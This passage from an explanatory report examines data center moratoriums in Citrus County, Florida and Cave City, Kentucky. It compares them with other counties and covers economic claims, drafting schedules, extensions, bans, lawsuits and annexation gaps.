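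A county or city that refuses a data center does risk losing the investment. Trump told governors and mayors in August that "there are plenty of places that want it", according to Local 10, and Kentucky's largest electric utility alone had 29 possible data center projects in March. But many of those will never be built. Energy Central describes companies reserving several sites when they plan to build on only one. A county that refuses a developer without a tenant may therefore lose a billion-dollar project or nothing. Even when a project is built, much of the money goes to chips and equipment made elsewhere, so the investment total greatly overstates what local people would gain.

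### Which claims hold up?

| Claim | Strength | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperscale campus can use as much power as hundreds of thousands of homes | Well supported | The operator's application for electric service |
| It would have few permanent jobs for its size | Well supported | A staffing commitment with penalties |
| Pollution can spread quickly through limestone | Well supported | Dye tests showing where water from the site goes |
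| A data center can become a major local taxpayer | Well supported | The tax agreement, including any discount |
| Household electric bills would rise | Depends on the contract and the grid | A cost study and the contract that regulators approve |
| It would strain the local water supply | Depends on the design | A daily limit in gallons that includes any power plant |
| Neighbors would lose sleep | Depends on the design | A sound study with a separate low-frequency limit |
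| Nearby homes would lose value | Weak so far | Sale prices before and after, compared with similar areas |
| A data center at Holder would bring 825 permanent jobs | Weak | A named operator's staffing plan |
| Residents would gain nothing | Weak | The tax agreement and a local hiring plan |
| The moratorium cost Citrus County billions | Weak | A company that was ready to build there |

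## What happens while a moratorium runs, and when it ends?

By early December 2026, both moratoriums were more than half over, and neither Citrus County nor Cave City appeared to have adopted new data center rules. Both moratoriums expire around May 2027. If the new rules aren't ready by then, each government will have to extend its moratorium or return to rules it thought inadequate. Returning to the old rules would leave Cave City worse off than Citrus County, because its planning director reads the old code as allowing data centers on any commercial or industrial land.

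### Citrus County's draft rules

Citrus County staff had finished a draft ordinance before the board adopted the moratorium, but no text, hearing date or vote has surfaced since June.

Citrus County leaders wanted to deal with water use, power demand and noise before they approved any project, according to Tampa Bay 28, but the county hasn't said what standards its rules will set. A landowner can't tell whether a data center would be a permitted or a conditional use, or how far it would have to be from homes. Palm Beach County staff have been more specific about their own rules, which may include wider buffers, sound studies, coordination with utilities, and development agreements (contracts that bind a developer to promises about a particular site).

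The schedule Hollins described in May left about a month between the planning commission's review and the board's meeting. A draft that reached the planning commission in early April could therefore become law before the moratorium ends, if nobody sends it back for changes.

SB 180, the 2025 hurricane recovery law, is a bigger problem because it may bar stricter rules until October 2027. Citrus County could rely on SB 484 to adopt rules sooner for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, though it would risk a lawsuit. Or it could wait and extend the moratorium by more than four months. The state legislature meets in March and April 2027, so the board should know whether lawmakers have changed SB 180 before it has to choose.

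The November elections will probably have little effect on Citrus County's moratorium. Florida elects county commissioners from even-numbered districts in midterm years, so two of the county's five seats are on the ballot. Even if both changed hands, three commissioners who voted for the moratorium would remain, unless one left early.

### Cave City's committee

After the May 20 vote, Glasgow News 1 reported that a new committee would work with the joint planning commission on long-term rules for data centers. Councilwoman Leticia Cline said the moratorium would give the city time to research how it could regulate or perhaps prohibit data centers. Cline serves on the committee with Andrew Bagshaw and Denny Doyle, who cast the only vote against the moratorium.

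In June, however, Bagshaw spoke of reviewing KIA's project, whose application nobody may process during the moratorium. The committee could study the project to learn what rules for data centers should cover, but studying one site would not be enough to write rules that would apply to every owner in the city.

Much of the early work concerned KIA's lawsuit. Wilson reported that the committee had met Aaron Smith, the city's outside lawyer, and that Bagshaw praised Smith's "aggressive approach". Cline told residents that special council meetings would go into closed session right after the pledge and a prayer. Kentucky allows closed sessions on pending litigation, but the planning commission must hold a public hearing on any new zoning text. Neither a draft nor the study the ordinance requires has become public.

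The lawsuit may be slowing the drafting of the rules. The planning commission is a defendant, and whatever it publishes about suitable land or available power could become evidence. It therefore has reason to draft carefully, but the city can't safely wait for the judge to rule, because the moratorium could expire first.

Planning director Kevin Myatt estimated that a revised draft would take 90 to 120 days. To have one ready by May 20, 2027, the commission would need to start between January 20 and February 19, or earlier to leave time for the council's two readings. Such work can overrun. Glasgow News 1 reported that Louisville's Metro Council reintroduced a moratorium in the spring while it waited for updated recommendations from its own planning commission.

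The council may also have changed by the time it decides whether to extend the moratorium. Kentucky cities elect council members every two years, so all six seats were up in November, and the new terms begin in January. Four of the six members voted for the moratorium, so two new members could change the outcome. *Here are six Kentucky counties where data centers could factor* (Sonka, 2026) reported that some candidates in local races elsewhere in the state were trying to harness voters' frustration with data centers.

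Palm Beach County dropped its plan to give this work to a resident task force and decided to look for consultants, at a cost of up to $2 million, according to *Palm Beach County scraps resident task force for AI data centers* (Hoffman, 2026). Cave City could hardly afford that. In *Preparing Putnam County for Large-Scale Data Center Development* (Florence, 2026), a candidate for the county commission in Putnam County, Florida, proposed a cheaper nine-member committee. Its members would come from the electric utility, the property appraiser's office, farming and the neighborhoods nearest to likely sites, and none could have active industry contracts. The committee would have to report at least 60 days before the moratorium expired. Cave City's ordinance also requires a study, but no deadline has been reported that would leave the council time to act on it.

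### Florida counties that followed Citrus County

A dozen local governments in Florida had moratoriums by late August (Kelley, 2026, *Hendry expected to halt data center proposals until it updates code*), but only a few are known to have looked to Citrus County. The best evidence of influence comes from Hernando County, its southern neighbor, where speakers cited Citrus and Jackson counties on June 23 before commissioners voted 4–0 for a one-year moratorium (Safuto, *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*). But the commissioners had signaled their support before the public spoke, and Commissioner John Allocco stressed the county's own Weeki Wachee River (Tampa Bay 28, *Hernando County leaders move forward with moratorium regulations for data centers*). Florence named Citrus, Clay and Nassau counties as precedents for Putnam County in July, and Palm Beach County's staff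 included Citrus in their comparison of ten moratoriums. Other counties are known only to have acted later. Clay and Lake counties advanced moratoriums on the same day as Hernando (XL1067, 2026, *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day*). Pasco County, which had asked Hernando for help, adopted one on July 14 (Arradondo, 2026, *Florida data center freeze*). Palm Beach County followed on September 24 (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*), and Orange County was considering one on December 1 (WFTV, 2026, *New data center applications face possible 12-month delay in Orange County*). All of them could have acted without Citrus County's example, because SB 484 had just given every Florida county a new legal argument for a moratorium.

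### Ending with new rules

A moratorium is supposed to end when the government adopts the rules it was waiting for. Some one-year moratoriums, including Clay County's and Palm Beach County's, end automatically if the county adopts its rules sooner. Miami-Dade County's has no fixed limit and lasts until the county adopts an ordinance, so it can't expire before the rules are in place, but the county is under much less pressure to finish them.

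On April 7, 2026, the mayor and commissioners of Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, adopted a first set of text amendments on data centers and immediately asked the planning commission to draft a second, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The second set was to include energy and water plans, limits on the size and clustering of data centers, community benefits, and disclosure of who would get power first in a shortage. It is unclear whether the vote ended the county's moratorium.

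Cave City could do the same if its planners can't agree on everything by May. A short amendment making data centers a conditional use would restore case-by-case review, and the details on noise and water could follow. But officials may lose interest once the first rules are in place. Port Wentworth's petitioners made that complaint about the ordinance their council passed in December 2025.

### Extending the moratorium

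Lake County, Florida, extended its moratorium on October 27, 2026, by six months, through June 2027. That implies the original would have expired in December. XL1067 had described a 12-month measure in June, so commissioners probably shortened it before the final vote. WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026) quotes an update, apparently from a commissioner, who wanted "a complete & total ban" but said most of the commission preferred a moratorium for now. The writer was also concerned that state lawmakers could limit local control over where data centers go. The extension lasts past the next legislative session.

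Its length may be deliberate. Florida's Bert Harris Act lets landowners seek compensation when a government action places an "inordinate burden" on their property. The act generally excludes temporary effects, but one that lasts more than a year may count. Lake County's moratorium should last about a year, including the extension. Citrus County's would last more than 16 months if the county extended it until October 2027.

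That would not automatically entitle anyone to money. An owner would have to show that the moratorium unfairly burdened an existing use, a reasonably foreseeable one, or a vested right. The owner of a pasture with no buyer would have a weak claim, but the owner of industrial land with a signed contract for a data center would have a better one. Leon County accepted some of this risk from the start by adopting an 18-month moratorium, though only for data centers of 50 megawatts or more.

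Lexington, Kentucky, went further than Lake County. Its council unanimously adopted a moratorium on June 9, 2026, and voted 11–0 on October 8 to extend it to October 31, 2027, making it nearly 17 months long. Dozens of people spoke to the council two days before the second vote. The council also advanced a text amendment to remove "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use in several zones, and asked the planning commission to consider a separate zone for data centers, according to the City of Lexington.

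Lexington prohibits any use that its code does not list as permitted or conditional in a zone. Once the text amendment removes data centers from a zone's list, they stay prohibited there after the moratorium expires, even if the new data center zone is not ready. On Myatt's reading, Cave City allows unlisted data centers, so it would need to add a restriction to prohibit them.

Cave City's ordinance lets the council extend the moratorium, but a second year would be harder to defend than the first. KIA already argues that the length has no connection to actual planning work, and that argument would be much stronger if the council extended the moratorium without a draft or a study. An extension usually takes a formal decision, so a government can't leave it until the last day. In DeKalb County, Georgia, for example, the planning director applied to extend the county's moratorium, with a public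 hearing on the request (DeKalb County, *Data Center Moratorium Extension*, 2025).

### Replacing it with a permanent ban

Woodford County, Kentucky, chose a permanent ban in September 2026, citing farmland preservation and community concerns, Niemeyer reported. A later county government could still repeal it.

Some Florida counties also want bans. Wakulla County commissioners told staff in June to draft one and planned public hearings, according to WTXL's *WAKULLA COUNTY* (2026). In August, Volusia County was drafting a ban for its unincorporated land, according to WFTV's *Volusia County considers permanent ban on large-scale data centers* (2026).

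Hernando County's attorney, Jon Jouben, told residents that a ban would be a "taking" under the Bert Harris Act but that a moratorium of a year or less would not. DeeVon Quirolo of the Sierra Club said at the same meeting that the law DeSantis had just signed lets counties ban the largest data centers. Florence reads that law as not authorizing an outright ban.

Both sides of this dispute overstate their case. SB 484 preserves planning powers "granted by law" and does not mention bans, so it neither clearly authorizes a ban nor rules one out. Jouben's warning is too broad because compensation under the act depends on the burden on a particular owner, and a data center ban leaves industrial land open to other uses. A ban would still be risky before October 2027, since a total prohibition is about as restrictive as a rule can be.

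### Lapsing or losing in court

If a moratorium expires without new rules in place, the old rules apply again. This would matter much less in Citrus County, where a developer with residential or agricultural land would still need the board to approve a rezoning, as Deltona did before it withdrew its request in June. The main exception is the existing industrial park at Holder, where it is uncertain whether the current zoning allows a data center.

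If Myatt is right about Cave City's code, any owner of commercial or industrial land there could apply to build a data center the day after the moratorium ends. A city that expects to miss its deadline should therefore vote on an extension well before May.

A lawsuit can end a moratorium early. Hill County, Texas, was sued over its moratorium and rescinded it before a judge ruled. If a Kentucky court accepted KIA's argument that Cave City's moratorium needed a planning commission hearing, other developers could also apply, at least until the council held the hearing and passed a new moratorium.

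### The gap at the city limits

A moratorium can also fail to stop a project while it is still in force, because it applies only to land regulated by the government that passed it. In August 2026, Mercer County, Kentucky, had what WKU Public Radio called a moratorium with "a city-sized hole". The county's fiscal court had passed a one-year moratorium on data center applications, but Burgin, a small city in the county, was considering annexing the farmland where a developer wanted to build.

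While the farmland remains outside Burgin, the developer can't apply to build a data center there. If the city annexes it, the county's moratorium no longer covers it, and the developer can apply under the city's rules. The city may also be able to zone the land for industry as part of the annexation, as Cave City did with the Branstetter farm in 2024.

Burgin residents filled city hall to oppose the annexation, and the council delayed its vote. Annexing the farmland could still revive the project, but Burgin could prevent that by refusing the annexation or passing its own moratorium. People who live near the farmland but outside the city can't vote for the city council, though they can vote for the county officials who stopped the project.

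Citrus County has a smaller version of the gap because its moratorium does not cover Crystal River or Inverness. But Florida generally requires land to adjoin a city before the city can annex it, and Holder is several miles from both. State law also keeps the county's land-use plan and zoning in force on annexed land until the city amends its own plan to include it. A developer would therefore need the city to annex the land and then amend its plan.

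In Cave City, the gap is in the surrounding county, which has no zoning. A developer could look for a site there, and KIA's suit to void the annexation of its land would, if it succeeds, return the project's current site to the county. The joint planning commission can't close this gap by writing better rules for Cave City, because the county government would have to adopt zoning too.

Lexington avoids the problem because its city and county governments have merged, so one moratorium covers all of Fayette County. Separate governments can reduce the problem by acting together. Savannah and Chatham County adopted 155-day moratoriums within weeks of each other, which made it harder for a developer to avoid a moratorium by crossing the city line. Smaller cities in the county, including Port Wentworth, still had to decide for themselves whether to adopt one.
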